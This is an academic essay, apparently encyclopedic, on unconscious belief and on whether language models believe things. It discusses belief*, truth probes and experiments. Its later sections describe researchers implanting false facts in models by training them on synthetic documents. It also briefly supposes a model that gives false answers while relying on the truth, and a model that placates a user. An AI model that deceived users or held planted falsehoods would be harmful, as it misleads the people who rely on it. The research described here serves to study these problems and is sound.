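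Suppose that the beer in Sydney's fridge is also her brother's birthday present. She has forgotten this, and gets up to fetch a bottle. If she had thought of the bottles as the present, she would have stayed in her chair. So the aspect under which she thinks of them affects what she does, even though she is talking about something else as she crosses the kitchen. If the aspect belongs only to a conscious thought that she could have had, it is hard to see how it could help explain why she walks to the fridge. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) and Prata's *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* (2022) both make this objection. Searle can reply that the neurons that moved her legs would also have caused the thought, but then the neurons explain the walk without any help from the aspect.

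### What "could become conscious" means

Even the conclusion is hard to state in a way that is both plausible and controversial. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that lets people observe their own language processing. Linguists could discover the rules of English by asking anyone who had taken it. Believers in unconscious rules have no reason to deny that such a pill is possible. If "could become conscious" means only that we can conceive of a way for it to happen, the Connection Principle is consistent with everything they claim.

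Searle needs to claim that the same state that is now unconscious could have been conscious. It would not help to say that someone could have a conscious thought with the same content, because linguists have conscious thoughts about the rules of English.

Fodor and Lepore reply with the example of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who cannot quite recall a word are better than chance at guessing its first letter, its stress pattern and how many syllables it has. One explanation is that the word's representation is active, but not active enough to become conscious. When it becomes active enough, its effects change completely, and the person can say the word and stop searching. The kind of mental state something is depends at least partly on its effects, so the conscious state may be a new one rather than the old one made conscious, just as a whisper of "The British are coming"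 by Paul Revere would not have been the same event as his shout.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. A defender can avoid it by claiming only that a believer is disposed to have a separate, conscious judgement with the same content. When Harry notices a colleague's plaid tie, his lasting opinion only has to make him think that the tie is hideous, without itself entering his mind.

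### Experience as the source of content

Other philosophers start from conscious thoughts and try to explain all content through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes theories on which consciousness is the source of intentionality, or at least comes before it in the order of explanation.

In an influential 2002 defence of this approach, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images or sounds that go with it. Someone who hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" may take it to be about guests or about journeys, and the two interpretations feel different even though the sounds are the same. They concluded that some contents depend on experience alone, so a being whose experiences had always matched Nora's would share those contents even if it were a brain in a vat that had never seen a café.

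If this is right, it could answer the sceptic who says that Nora means quus. Her conscious thought about addition would have its content because of what it is like to think it. Kripke pointed out that a special feeling could accompany quus just as well as plus. A defender would reply that the experience does more than accompany the thought, and that nobody could have it while thinking of quus. But this comes close to asserting that Nora's experience settles the matter without explaining how. What it is like to add £6 and £8 does not obviously determine the answer for numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime.

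*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the approach a nonstarter because so much of what the mind represents is unconscious. Defenders of the approach have several replies. Kriegel (2013) says that Galen Strawson sometimes seems to hold that only experiences have intentionality, a view he also finds in the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. On this view, nothing in the sleeping Jones is strictly about anything. He merely has a brain that will produce certain thoughts when he wakes. Pitt said something similar about the silent singer.

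Brie Gertler excludes standing beliefs from the mind for a different reason. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes the address of a museum in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Gertler thinks that if we accept this, we will have to count much more than notebooks as part of the mind. She prefers to deny that standing beliefs are part of the mind, whether they are on paper or in the brain.

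One can resist her conclusion by finding a difference between Otto's notebook and a memory, such as the fact that he has to read the notebook. And neither she nor Strawson can easily attribute Sydney's walk to the fridge to Sydney's mind, unless Sydney was thinking about beer at the time.

Horgan and George Graham allow unconscious states to have content as long as they belong to a network that includes conscious ones. Kriegel instead proposes that an unconscious state has the content that an ideal interpreter would assign to it. The interpreter's thoughts are conscious and have content in their own right, while the unconscious state has its content only derivatively, like the word "eggs" on a shopping list. No such interpreter has to exist, so Mina could have her belief about the bus before anyone wondered what she believed. But if the interpreter supplies the consciousness, it is not obvious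 why Mina has to be conscious too, since an ideal interpreter could presumably make just as much sense of a being that felt nothing.

### Why Smithies thinks belief needs experience

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies (2012) argues that consciousness is necessary for belief but not for content. He relies on an illusion in which surrounding circles make a coin look larger or smaller than it is. When people reach for the coin, however, their fingers open to the right width. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale explain this by separate pathways in the visual system, one for recognising objects and another for guiding action. The pathway that guides the hand seems to represent the coin's size correctly, although the person's experience does not. Smithies adds that bees and desert ants may navigate using representations of this kind, whether or not they are conscious.

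In Smithies's view, such states are not beliefs because it makes no sense to call them reasonable or unreasonable. Suppose, to use Stephen Stich's example, that a woman's brain uses a certain grammatical rule when she listens to English, and she also believes that if English has that rule, Chomsky is badly mistaken. She doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, and nobody could criticise her for this. If she *believed* that English had the rule, she would be committed to the conclusion.

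Stich explained the difference by saying that beliefs combine with one another in inference, which the states of the language system hardly ever do. Smithies tests this explanation with two versions of the example. In the first, the woman consciously judges that English has the rule whenever she considers it, but never connects this with her opinion about Chomsky. She is making a mistake like Nadia's on the way to the library, so the state behind her judgement is a belief. In the second, she concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, although she would not judge that English has the rule if someone asked. Her conclusion seems to come from nowhere, and she is not justified in drawing it. Smithies concludes that the difference depends on whether the content is available to conscious judgement, not on how well the state is connected with others.

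Smithies therefore defines believing something as being disposed to judge it consciously when the question comes up. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* makes clear that such a belief lasts through dreamless sleep. So he can accept nearly everything this account of Jones requires and still deny that a being without experiences believes anything.

The examples suggest that a belief must be available when its owner considers the question, but they do not show that considering it has to feel like something. A being with no experience might say "English has that rule" when asked, give its evidence, and withdraw the claim when the evidence fails. Smithies would say that this being does not really reflect on its opinions, because reflection depends on introspection, and one can introspect only conscious states or states defined by their links to conscious ones. Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, asks what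 experience could contribute here if an unconscious duplicate goes through all the same causes and effects. He also wonders whether the reasons for accepting unconscious representations in psychology are equally good reasons for calling the duplicate rational.

In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies argues that conviction is enough for belief. He describes a man who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, despite having little evidence for this and plenty against it. Yet the man feels no anxiety and does not call the police. The man is plainly irrational, and Smithies thinks we can explain this only if his conviction is a belief, because merely imagining an impostor without good evidence would not be irrational. Schwitzgebel would want to see more of the dispositions that usually go with belief before saying that the man believes it.

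The argument seems too quick, because we also criticise people for fears that have no basis in the evidence, and a fear of flying need not be a belief that the plane will crash. The man's feeling of conviction may be subject to some of the same standards as belief without being a belief. Smithies's argument about Juliet is stronger. She sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, and she feels convinced of it. He thinks we must credit her with that belief to say what her behaviour fails to live up to.

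### Crane's worldview

Searle and Smithies both assume that a person has particular unconscious beliefs, each linked to a conscious thought with the same content. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question that assumption. They think a person has a "Worldview", meaning all of her unconscious psychological dispositions taken together. This Worldview does not divide into one disposition for each thing we say she believes. When we say Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, we are using a simplified model of her Worldview.

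Juliet's case shows why Crane and Farkas think the usual models can mislead. If a professor like her invites only white students to meetings after class, she may simply enjoy their company more. Her behaviour would still be unjust, but an unconscious belief that white students are cleverer might have no part in it. Crane and Farkas warn against assuming that whatever lies behind people's behaviour must resemble the judgements they make aloud.

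In Crane's own work, conscious thought makes a person's worldview determinate. Before Sydney thinks about the beer, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes about it. When she says to herself that there's beer in the fridge, she gives her worldview a definite form. This account avoids having to count her unstored beliefs, and it explains why people sometimes learn what they think by putting it into words. But writing the sentence on a shopping list would also give her worldview a definite form, and a machine could print the same sentence. Crane needs to explain what the conscious thought contributes that the words do not.

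### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves and works as we do in every relevant respect but has no experiences. A sceptic about Smithies's view can argue that if we can conceive of a zombie at all, we can conceive of one with beliefs. Sydney's zombie twin would say that there was beer in the fridge, go to get it, and turn back on hearing that her brother had drunk it. We could predict and explain everything she did by what she wanted and believed.

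Ned Block would apply similar reasoning to Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Suppose that Data's silicon brain does for him what our brains do for us. Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious. But he thinks Data has thoughts and beliefs either way, because Data's internal states play the right part in producing his behavior. Some philosophers reject the example because they think being conscious consists in having states with the right role in thinking. On that view, Data is conscious and a zombie is impossible.

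Galen Strawson imagined creatures, the Weather Watchers, that are almost the reverse of zombies. They are rooted to the ground of their planet and take a keen interest in the weather, but have neither the capacity nor the disposition to behave in any way. Strawson thinks they have beliefs about the weather, and it is difficult to disagree if we accept his description. The case counts against the view that belief consists in dispositions to behave, but it doesn't show that belief requires experience. One could hold that either inner conviction or outward behaviour is enough for belief without the other.

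Chalmers suggested that we could remove any reference to experience from the concept of belief and call what remained "pseudobelief", which would still explain most of the behaviour that belief explains. This seems correct, but we also use beliefs to explain feelings, such as Sydney's disappointment at an empty fridge, which her twin doesn't feel. For this sort of reason, Schwitzgebel counts a being with no experiences as an in-between case at best, though he has no strong objection to a more practical notion of belief that ignores experience.

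There is little evidence about whether most people would say that zombies have beliefs. Schwitzgebel says only that intuitions on the question "probably diverge". He cites experiments by Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma, who asked in *Zombie Intuitions* whether people's judgements that zombies are conceivable depend on how the case is worded. Wording could also affect judgements about whether zombies have beliefs, since the word "zombie" brings to mind a shambling corpse, which people are unlikely to think has opinions.

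Schwitzgebel thinks that having the wrong experiences would trouble us more than having none. Someone might always say that plaid dungarees are hideous and refuse to wear them, yet feel secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or hear only the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. If she troubles us more than a zombie, which has no experiences, this may be because delight is evidence of a contrary opinion, while a lack of experience isn't evidence of any opinion.

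Brandom's account of commitment gives a further reason to doubt that experience matters. Karl did not have to ask what Ines felt before adding meat to her commitments. If her zombie twin had told him there was pancetta in the soup, he could have kept score the same way and been just as entitled to warn Rohan. Being committed is a status, like being in debt, and it does not feel like anything. But a lobbyist can commit herself publicly to a claim she does not believe, so commitment alone would not make the zombie a believer.

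### Dispositions without experience

Suppose a household robot has all of Sydney's dispositions to speak and act. It fetches beer from the fridge, tells visitors there is some left, and adds beer to the shopping list when her brother finishes the last bottle. Suppose too that it has never had an experience and never could.

| View | Is any state of the robot about the beer? | Does it believe that there is beer in the fridge? |
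|---|---|---|
| Searle | No, it only behaves as if it had such a state | No |
| Strawson | No, because only experiences are about anything | No |
| Horgan and Graham | No, because it has no conscious states for the others to connect with | No |
| Kriegel | Apparently yes, if an ideal interpreter would assign it one | Apparently yes, though the content is derived |
| Smithies | It may well have one | No, because it is not disposed to feel or consciously judge that there is |
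| Crane | Perhaps, but no conscious thought makes its content determinate | Only as a simplified description |
| Schwitzgebel | Yes, in so far as it counts as believing | At best it is an in-between case |
| Traditional dispositionalism | Yes | Yes |
| Representationalism | It depends on what the robot stores and how it uses it | It depends on the same facts |

If standing beliefs are not part of the mind, as Gertler holds, then while Sydney is talking about something else, her information about the beer is no more part of a mind than the robot's is. She differs from the robot only in that she will sometimes think about beer consciously. Smithies can say that she differs from it even before she does so, because she is already disposed to make a conscious judgement. But that disposition has no effect on her walk to the fridge unless she exercises it, and the robot can make the same journey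 without it.

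## Criteria for saying that a language model believes something

The household robot had all of Sydney's dispositions by stipulation. With a real language model, we have to find out what its dispositions are and decide which ones matter. Philosophers have proposed several sets of criteria, and an easy way to compare them is to ask what each would require for a model to believe that Paris is the capital of France.

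### Weights, activations and text

A language model is a network of simple units whose connections each have a number, called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers train the network on an enormous amount of text by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions, after which the weights normally stay fixed. When someone types a question, the network turns each word into a long list of temporary numbers, called activations, and revises these lists layer by layer using the other words. It then calculates a probability for each possible next word. The system picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

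Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the weights of a neural network would encode its standing attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and the activations would encode its occurrent ones. A model could then still have the standing belief about Paris when nobody was using it.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw the same distinction in replying to an argument based on Grace Helton's work. Helton holds that people believe something only if they can give it up when faced with strong contrary evidence. What a user types can change a model's activations but not its weights. So if Helton is right, a model might have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. That would reverse Crane's view of people, on which all beliefs are standing.

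It is harder to say whether the text of a conversation can hold some of a model's beliefs. Suppose Marta mentions at the start of a conversation that she is moving to Paris, and half an hour later asks which language course to take. The model recommends French. The weights contain nothing about her move, and the activations have changed many times since she mentioned it. The transcript preserved the information, much as Otto's notebook preserved the address of the museum.

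Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose Marta asks a model where to renew her Peruvian passport, and its reasoning trace includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France, so the embassy will be there." The sentence looks like an occurrent belief, like Sydney's thought that there is beer in the fridge. But it also works like a note, because it stays in the text and the model can use it again later. It may not show how the model reached its answer. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that models' accounts of their own working are often misleading.

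Activations are also an unreliable guide to what a model believes. If Marta asks what would be different if Lyon were the capital of France, the activations may well encode the proposition that Lyon is the capital, but only as a supposition.

The claim that a language model's weights encode standing beliefs means different things to different philosophers. A dispositionalist can say that the weights merely explain why the model is disposed to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, as the structure of rubber explains why a band is elastic. A representationalist has to find something in the model that represents this fact. The problem of unstored beliefs applies here too, because the same weights will lead the model to deny that Paris is the capital of Peru, whether or not anyone ever wrote that down.

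### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel wants to describe such systems without first settling whether they are conscious. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires the behavioural dispositions that go with a belief, and cognitive dispositions that we can define in terms of behaviour, but no experiences. By his criteria, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

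- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so when the fact is relevant to something else, such as where the French president probably lives;
- it rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly combines the fact with its other beliefs* when the result matters to what it is writing. If a story sends a diplomat to the French capital, for example, she should later be able to walk along the Seine.

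These dispositions should also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes up. Schwitzgebel leaves these criteria deliberately imprecise, like his account of human belief.

In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models were too inconsistent to have most beliefs*. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes ranked them below. That March, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought that models did much better on common knowledge, such as the fact about Paris.

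Newer models have replaced both of these, and his general verdict now looks too pessimistic. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models on medical screening, forecasting the results of experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players hide their roles. It concludes that, at least in such settings, belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models will do.

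Stability is still a difficulty. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found conversations that led models to reverse or suspend even basic commitments, although some newer models resisted for longer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can support two claims about equally strongly while one is much more stable than the other. We therefore have to ask about a model's beliefs* one at a time and look at what changed its answer. Telling a model that the French government moved to Lyon last week gives it some evidence, but typing "you're wrong" five times gives it very little.

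Schwitzgebel expects people to forget the asterisk eventually. He imagines a nurse's robot that goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, finds it empty, and asks whether somebody moved them. People would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were there. He thinks such a description need only be good enough for the purpose at hand, and this one is good enough for predicting where the robot will go. Someone who suspects a model of lying needs to know more, because a model might give the same false answer whenever anyone asked but rely on the truth when planning. Its behaviour would probably reveal this eventually, but it would be better to find out sooner.

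### Looking for a mark of truth

One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this does not work with a model, which cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for something that distinguishes sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false, and that helps determine what it writes.

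Researchers use probes to look for a difference between a language model's activations for true sentences and for false ones. A probe is a small separate program that receives the activations but not the sentence, and learns to predict whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a probe has found anything like a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

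| Standard | What it requires | What it requires in the case of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about facts that the model ought to have learned. | It classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true. |
| Coherence | Its results are consistent and do not depend on wording. | It classifies "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. |
| Uniformity | The same method works for different subjects. | The probe that works for capitals also works for numbers and plants. |
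| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text. | If researchers change the mark on the sentence to "false", the model gives worse directions to the French parliament. |

The accuracy criterion has to allow for false beliefs, so it does not require every belief to be true. A model trained only on books that call Lyon the capital of France might reasonably believe that it is. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a standard of reasonableness might be more appealing philosophically, but it would be much harder to test. They start with settled facts for much the same reason that Davidson assumed people are largely right about the world.

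When a probe is tested on settled facts, it might be detecting something other than truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and most Westerners believe it, so the probe could be detecting either of those properties. Coherence does not rule out these alternatives, because most Westerners' beliefs about capitals are also consistent. Testing on more varied sentences helps. For example, one set of probes that had seemed accurate failed when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

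The standard of use concerns what the model does. In one example, someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the activations so that the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on its representation of that claim's truth to give advice. This test is harder to apply to a model whose aims are unknown, because true beliefs would also help a model mislead people.

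Uniformity seems the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it partly because it makes representations more useful to researchers. If a model tracked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. We credit Sydney with beliefs about both beer and arithmetic without asking whether her brain handles them in the same way. A probe that works only for cities may be poor at finding other beliefs, but that is no reason to deny that the model has a belief about Paris.

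### Belief, supposition and acceptance

Chalmers calls the wider project of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". He argues that researchers need to know which proposition a model represents as well as which concepts are active, since a model in which the concepts of killing and of humans are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model might believe that an earthquake has occurred or have an earthquake as its goal. Ideally, researchers would keep a log of all of a system's important attitudes over time, which Chalmers calls "thought logging". The log of Marta's conversation might record that the model believed Paris was the capital, supposed for a moment that Lyon was, and aimed to find an embassy.

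Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind, to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat could have these attitudes, if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The standard for them is much more permissive than the one for belief*, which requires a pattern of answers and inferences. If a thermostat qualifies, it is unsurprising that a language model has some attitude to the proposition about Paris, and the more interesting question is which attitude it has.

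Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show whether a language model believes something. They think a model might accept claims without believing them, as a lawyer may accept in court that his client is innocent. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide what people say and have to be reasonably consistent with one another, so a representation might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. The difference appears only when the situation changes, because acceptance, unlike belief, varies with what is at stake.

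Researchers would therefore have to test how the model uses the fact about Paris in different conversations. They could ask for it in a quiz, in a novel about a France governed from Lyon, and when Marta is about to pay for a hotel. They could also change how much of the earlier conversation the model has, or give it tools such as a search engine. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Scientists had to notice that birds fly before they could ask what feathers contribute.

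Activations alone cannot show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it, and the standard of use already requires researchers to look at behaviour. But internal evidence can help where behaviour is ambiguous. If a model agrees with a user who insists that the capital of France is Lyon, it may have changed its belief or may only be going along with the user. A probe that had proved reliable in many clearer cases would give some evidence about which had happened.

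### Acting on a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs requires both internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have representations. Some of a model's internal states carry information about the world and affect what it writes, and training has selected those states much as natural selection does in Millikan's account. They are less sure that models have the required dispositions to act. If a model believes a fact about Paris, that belief should help it achieve something, as a person's belief that there is beer in the fridge helps her get one.

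Models can now act in this way. An agent, a model connected to tools such as a web browser, could find Marta a hotel near the embassy and book it. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate because users set an agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies that different stages of training produced.

The point about goals seems weak. A human travel agent also books the hotel because Marta asked, and still believes just as firmly that the hotel is in Paris. Starting each session with a blank slate matters for what Marta has told the model, unless the system saves memories between sessions. It matters much less for the fact about Paris, which the model learned in training and can use in every session.

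The patchwork is a more serious problem, because it could make a model's behaviour depend on small changes in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One of their replies is that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. That would explain why it might agree that the capital is Lyon. But without separate evidence of the hidden belief, one could use the same reply to defend any model, however erratic.

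*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues that this is the wrong place to start. Cappelen and Dever say that if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, we can simply observe that it understands the question and answers it correctly. On their view, anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

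A sceptic will question the first step, because a railway departure board reliably gives the time of the next train, but nobody concludes that it knows the time. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the board does not answer a variety of questions, and that we also recognise human minds from ordinary observation, without examining brains. But if "answer" implies knowledge, the sceptic will dispute that ChatGPT answers questions. If it only means producing a suitable reply, we still need an argument that suitable replies show knowledge. The range and consistency of the replies could provide one, but that argument would rely on criteria like Schwitzgebel's.

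Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating mistakes as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that one muddled answer about manganese shows that a model believes nothing, but it does not address Schwitzgebel's question about particular beliefs. A child who says "iron" one minute and "cobalt" the next certainly has a mind, but probably has no settled belief about which element is the right answer.

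### What would have the belief?

Suppose Marta asks the model to play Marcel, the mayor of Lyon in a novel where the French government has moved there. She asks Marcel what the capital of France is, and the reply is "Lyon". Meanwhile, the same model is telling thousands of other people that the capital is Paris. We might attribute beliefs to the trained network that all these conversations share, to each conversation separately, or to the character that the model is playing.

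We have good reason to say that the network believes the fact about Paris, since its weights encoded that fact before any of these conversations began. We have no such reason to say it believes that Marta is moving there, because that information is only in the text of her conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent. A model playing chess would then be one agent, which wants to win and has no interest in poetry, and the same model writing a poem the next day would be another. If two sessions gave different answers about waffles, two agents would disagree, and neither would have to be inconsistent. The suggestion does not help with a model that contradicts itself within a single conversation. It also means that the agent has to keep its beliefs when Marta stops for lunch, while the network does nothing for her. A dispositionalist can accept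 this because the network would still answer "Paris" if she came back and asked, and Jones keeps his beliefs while he sleeps in much the same way.

The third possibility comes from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. We can then use beliefs and desires to predict what the character will say, as we do with characters in a novel, without supposing that anything really has them. They offered this mainly as a way of interpreting chatbots, but it suggests the objection, to everyone who attributes beliefs to models, that the helpful assistant that says "Paris" may be a fictional character like Marcel.

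*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares this "mere roleplay" view with two others, that language models are mindless machines and that they are minimal cognitive agents. People often defend the mindless-machine view by saying that a model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that we can describe the same system at several levels, and that describing a person's neurons would not make it false that she wants a beer. Millière and Buckner add that a model's training goal does not fully describe what the trained model does.

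Role-play explains some of what models say about themselves better than belief does. Shevlin describes a test in which a Claude model ran a small vending business at the AI company Anthropic. The model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Since it had no body, this looks much more like imitation of what people write than a belief that guided its actions.

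But Shevlin points out that we can usually predict what characters in a play will do because an actor or author with real beliefs is behind them. If nothing behind the assistant has beliefs, we need another explanation of why attributing beliefs to it is so useful. The model may combine common patterns from human writing, much as players of the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse" make a picture together while each sees only a fragment. This explanation fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but is less convincing for newer assistants that take in new information and keep to a purpose.

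A dispositionalist can reply more directly that a stable enough role already has the dispositions that make up a belief*. An actor playing Hamlet is only pretending because he also has dispositions outside the part. If the theatre catches fire, he will run for the exit. Marcel's belief about Lyon is also a pretence, because the model will normally go back to Paris when Marta needs a train to her embassy. The assistant's answer is different if the model relies on it in both quizzes and bookings and returns to it after every story. Anyone who still calls this pretence has to explain what else a real believer would be disposed to do. Schwitzgebel and Smithies would mention conscious experience, but it is hard to think of any behaviour that the model lacks.

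Shevlin suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others in inference, and how much feeling goes with it. The model's state about Paris might rate highly on inference but presumably involves no feeling. A chess computer's "beliefs" would rate lower on inference because they concern only chess. Shevlin sets aside whether belief requires consciousness or a stronger kind of content, so Searle could accept all these comparisons and still say that the model only behaves as if it had beliefs.

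If we attribute beliefs to language models, we need not always attribute them to the same thing. The trained network is a natural choice for facts it can use in every conversation. But when the model recommends a French course, it combines what it learned about Paris in training with what Marta said about her move. Neither the network nor the transcript alone contains both pieces of information. Only the network processing that transcript has both, so the conversation is the best candidate when beliefs have to be combined.

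## What experiments show about the beliefs of language models

Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can also say which country has Paris as its capital. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a language model that can answer one question about a fact can also answer related ones, whether its activations distinguish true sentences from false ones, and whether it can report on its own states. Most of these experiments used models older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so some of the failures they found may no longer occur.

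### Facts learned in one direction

During training, a model reads both that Paris is the capital of France and that the capital of France is Paris, so correct answers do not show that it inferred either from the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of imaginary celebrities and paired them at random. They then trained models on sentences that always put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description and left it to supply the name, it was no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than a random name.

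This is a test of implicit belief. The converse follows immediately, just as in Brandom's example it follows from Pittsburgh being west of Philadelphia that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh. A person who had learned about Daphne could immediately work out who directed the film. By Dennett's criterion of swift derivability, the models therefore lacked a belief that any person who had learned the same fact would have had.

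The failure concerns what a model has learned in training. A model can usually reverse the sentence about Daphne if it is in the conversation. People have a milder version of the same trouble. A student who has practised translating French words into English may get stuck going the other way, though she would recognise the French word in a list. Similarly, *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models could often pick out the right person when the question listed her among the possible answers, at least if they had learned the fact with the name first. So the models seem to have stored something about who directed the film, but the description alone did not retrieve it.

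The way a model is trained affects how badly it suffers from the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text. On one reversal test GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0, though a new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also improved results greatly in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These remedies show that the curse is not a fixed limit of neural networks. But a model that has read a fact in both directions may have stored it twice rather than inferred one version from the other.

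### Implanting a false fact

A single sentence about Daphne is a thin lesson. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs with much richer material, and then tested how far these beliefs spread. One of their 24 false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried three ways of implanting each fact in a model called Llama 3.3 70B:

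- They stated the fact as persuasively as possible in instructions at the start of the conversation, which left the weights unchanged.
- They edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which aims to change the few connections that link a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to the answer.
- They trained the model on 40,000 documents that fitted the false fact, such as news articles and textbook chapters, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Another language model had written the documents.

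Slocum and colleagues then gave the models tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For example, they asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. A separate model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that did not clearly fit either.

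The instructed model and the document-trained model used most of the false facts in these tasks, but the directly edited model did not. Editing often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged.

The researchers challenged the models produced by the two successful methods. They told each model that somebody had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The instructed model often gave up the claim, while the document-trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Slocum and colleagues also implanted facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and let it produce up to about 1,200 words or pieces of words before answering. No way of prolonging the reasoning consistently weakened the false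 beliefs.

This is good evidence for belief*, Schwitzgebel's term for the behavioural side of belief. It also suggests a way to separate believing from accepting. The instructed model resembles the lawyer who accepts in court that his client is innocent, since it relied on the claim while the instructions required it to and abandoned the claim under pressure. The document-trained model maintained the claim in different settings, as a believer would.

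The plausibility of the claim mattered a great deal. Training on documents could get the model to accept that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, but it worked less well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when the researchers asked for a critique of a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has stored the false law and the correct law in separate fragments, and that the wording of the task determines which one it retrieves.

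The experiment does not cleanly measure inference, because the descriptions on which the documents were based included some of each fact's consequences. Some of what looks like reasoning about bakeries may be recall. The variety of documents also seems to have mattered, since training on paraphrases of a single description produced much less spread than training on many kinds of document. Perhaps models acquire connected beliefs mainly when the training text already connects them.

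### What a probe can show

A representationalist wants to know what is inside the model as well as how it behaves. The usual tool is the probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation *h* a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *b* is a constant. The researchers use labelled sentences to adjust the weights so that true sentences score above zero and false ones below it. They then test the probe on new sentences. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction".

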